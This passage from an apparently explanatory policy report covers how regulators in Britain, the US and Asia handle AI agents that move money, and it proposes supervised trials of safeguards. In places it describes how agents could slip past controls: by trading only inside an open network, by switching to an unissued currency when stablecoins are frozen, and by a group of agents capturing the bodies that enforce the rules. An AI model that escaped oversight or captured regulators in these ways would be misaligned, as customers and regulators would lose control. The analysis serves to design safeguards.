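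Britain has guidance but no dedicated law yet. On 24 November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, explains that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. Firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what it may do and how the customer can get help, and should consider whether to accept its payments. Technology companies may also need FCA authorisation, depending on what their agents do.

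PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA is planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The British government wants industry to lead on technical standards but is open to legislating, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The United States appears to have no federal law specifically for agent payments, so existing rules on cards and bank transfers apply. Members of Congress discussed the issue on 2 September. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes the central question as who sent an agent and who takes responsibility when it moves money. Senator Warner's bill on agents' records is still only a proposal.

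In Asia, the most relevant measures seem to be more general. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit agents' powers and define the points where a person must approve an action. South Korea's AI law took effect the same month and requires human supervision of "high-impact" systems, including some used in hiring and lending. India requires two-factor authentication for most digital payments. It also requires that customers get at least 24 hours' notice before a recurring payment so that they can opt out, which is a working example of a clearance period.

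### When trade moves out of reach

If the EU enforces all its rules, a marketplace can't escape them simply by moving its office to a country that has none. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market. A European regulator can also act against local stores, delivery companies and banks that deal with the marketplace. Enforcement is easiest for physical goods, because somebody has to bring Ruth's washing machine to her house.

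An open network with no operator is harder to control. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls in such settings depend increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action, and that no existing organisation is responsible for some of the risks. A regulator could still control the exchange of stablecoins into ordinary money. People need dollars or euros for rent, wages and taxes, and only a limited number of banks and exchanges convert stablecoins on a large scale. These companies could refuse money that doesn't come from a registered agent.

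Checks on withdrawals wouldn't reach trade that stays inside the network. Suppose agents sell each other $100 million of computing time, data and code in a month, and their owners withdraw $5 million in profit. The checks would cover an amount equal to 5% of the trade. The companies that issue the major stablecoins can also freeze tokens, which gives regulators more reach, but agents could switch to a currency that nobody issues or controls.

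The exchange is also a poor place to enforce most of the safeguards. It can check that a payment has a registered owner, but it can't verify whether a person approved the purchase, whether Leila had time to bid, or whether Tom got an explanation. Some harms, such as leaking a customer's private data, can happen outside the exchange.

Controlling the exchange helps trace owners and limit losses, but it isn't enough to protect human access. Duties on companies that serve local customers and hire local workers would do more, because those companies can't move all of their business onto an open network. Trade in purely digital services would remain the largest gap.

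Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements so that no country becomes a haven for unsafe agents. They also warn that a group of agents, as well as a powerful company, could capture the bodies that enforce the rules. Giving registration, investigation and appeals to separate bodies would make capture harder, but it would also slow decisions.

### Trials under a regulator's supervision

Much of the case for these remedies rests on argument, so regulators should test them before making them compulsory. A supervised trial is known in EU law as a "regulatory sandbox". It may let real customers spend ordinary money in ordinary shops, which makes it different from a sandboxed agent economy. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up national sandboxes for AI, and the EU's AI Office may run one for the whole bloc, according to the law firm CMS. In Britain, the FCA already helps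 firms test agents through its AI Lab, and Albu reports that the regulator plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers.

A useful trial would randomly give some shoppers an approval screen and others only a spending limit. If 2% of purchases went wrong without the screen and 1% with it, the trial would need about 2,300 purchases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the screen instead reduced disasters from two in 10,000 purchases to one, each group would need about 235,000 purchases. Trials can therefore provide good evidence about everyday mistakes fairly soon, but not about rare disasters.

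The regulator should also measure the effects on people other than shoppers, such as how many sales small shops make when agents have to wait for the shops' offers. If it measured only shoppers' losses, it might conclude that the wait was pointless.

A regulator could test whether a safeguard would survive competition by making it compulsory for every firm in some cities and voluntary in others. Randomly assigning shoppers can't show this. If firms in the voluntary cities dropped the safeguard soon after a rival did, while complaints and refunds rose, this would be much better evidence of a race to the bottom than anything available now. The results would probably understate the problem, because firms that volunteer for trials may be unusually careful and all firms may behave better while a regulator is watching.
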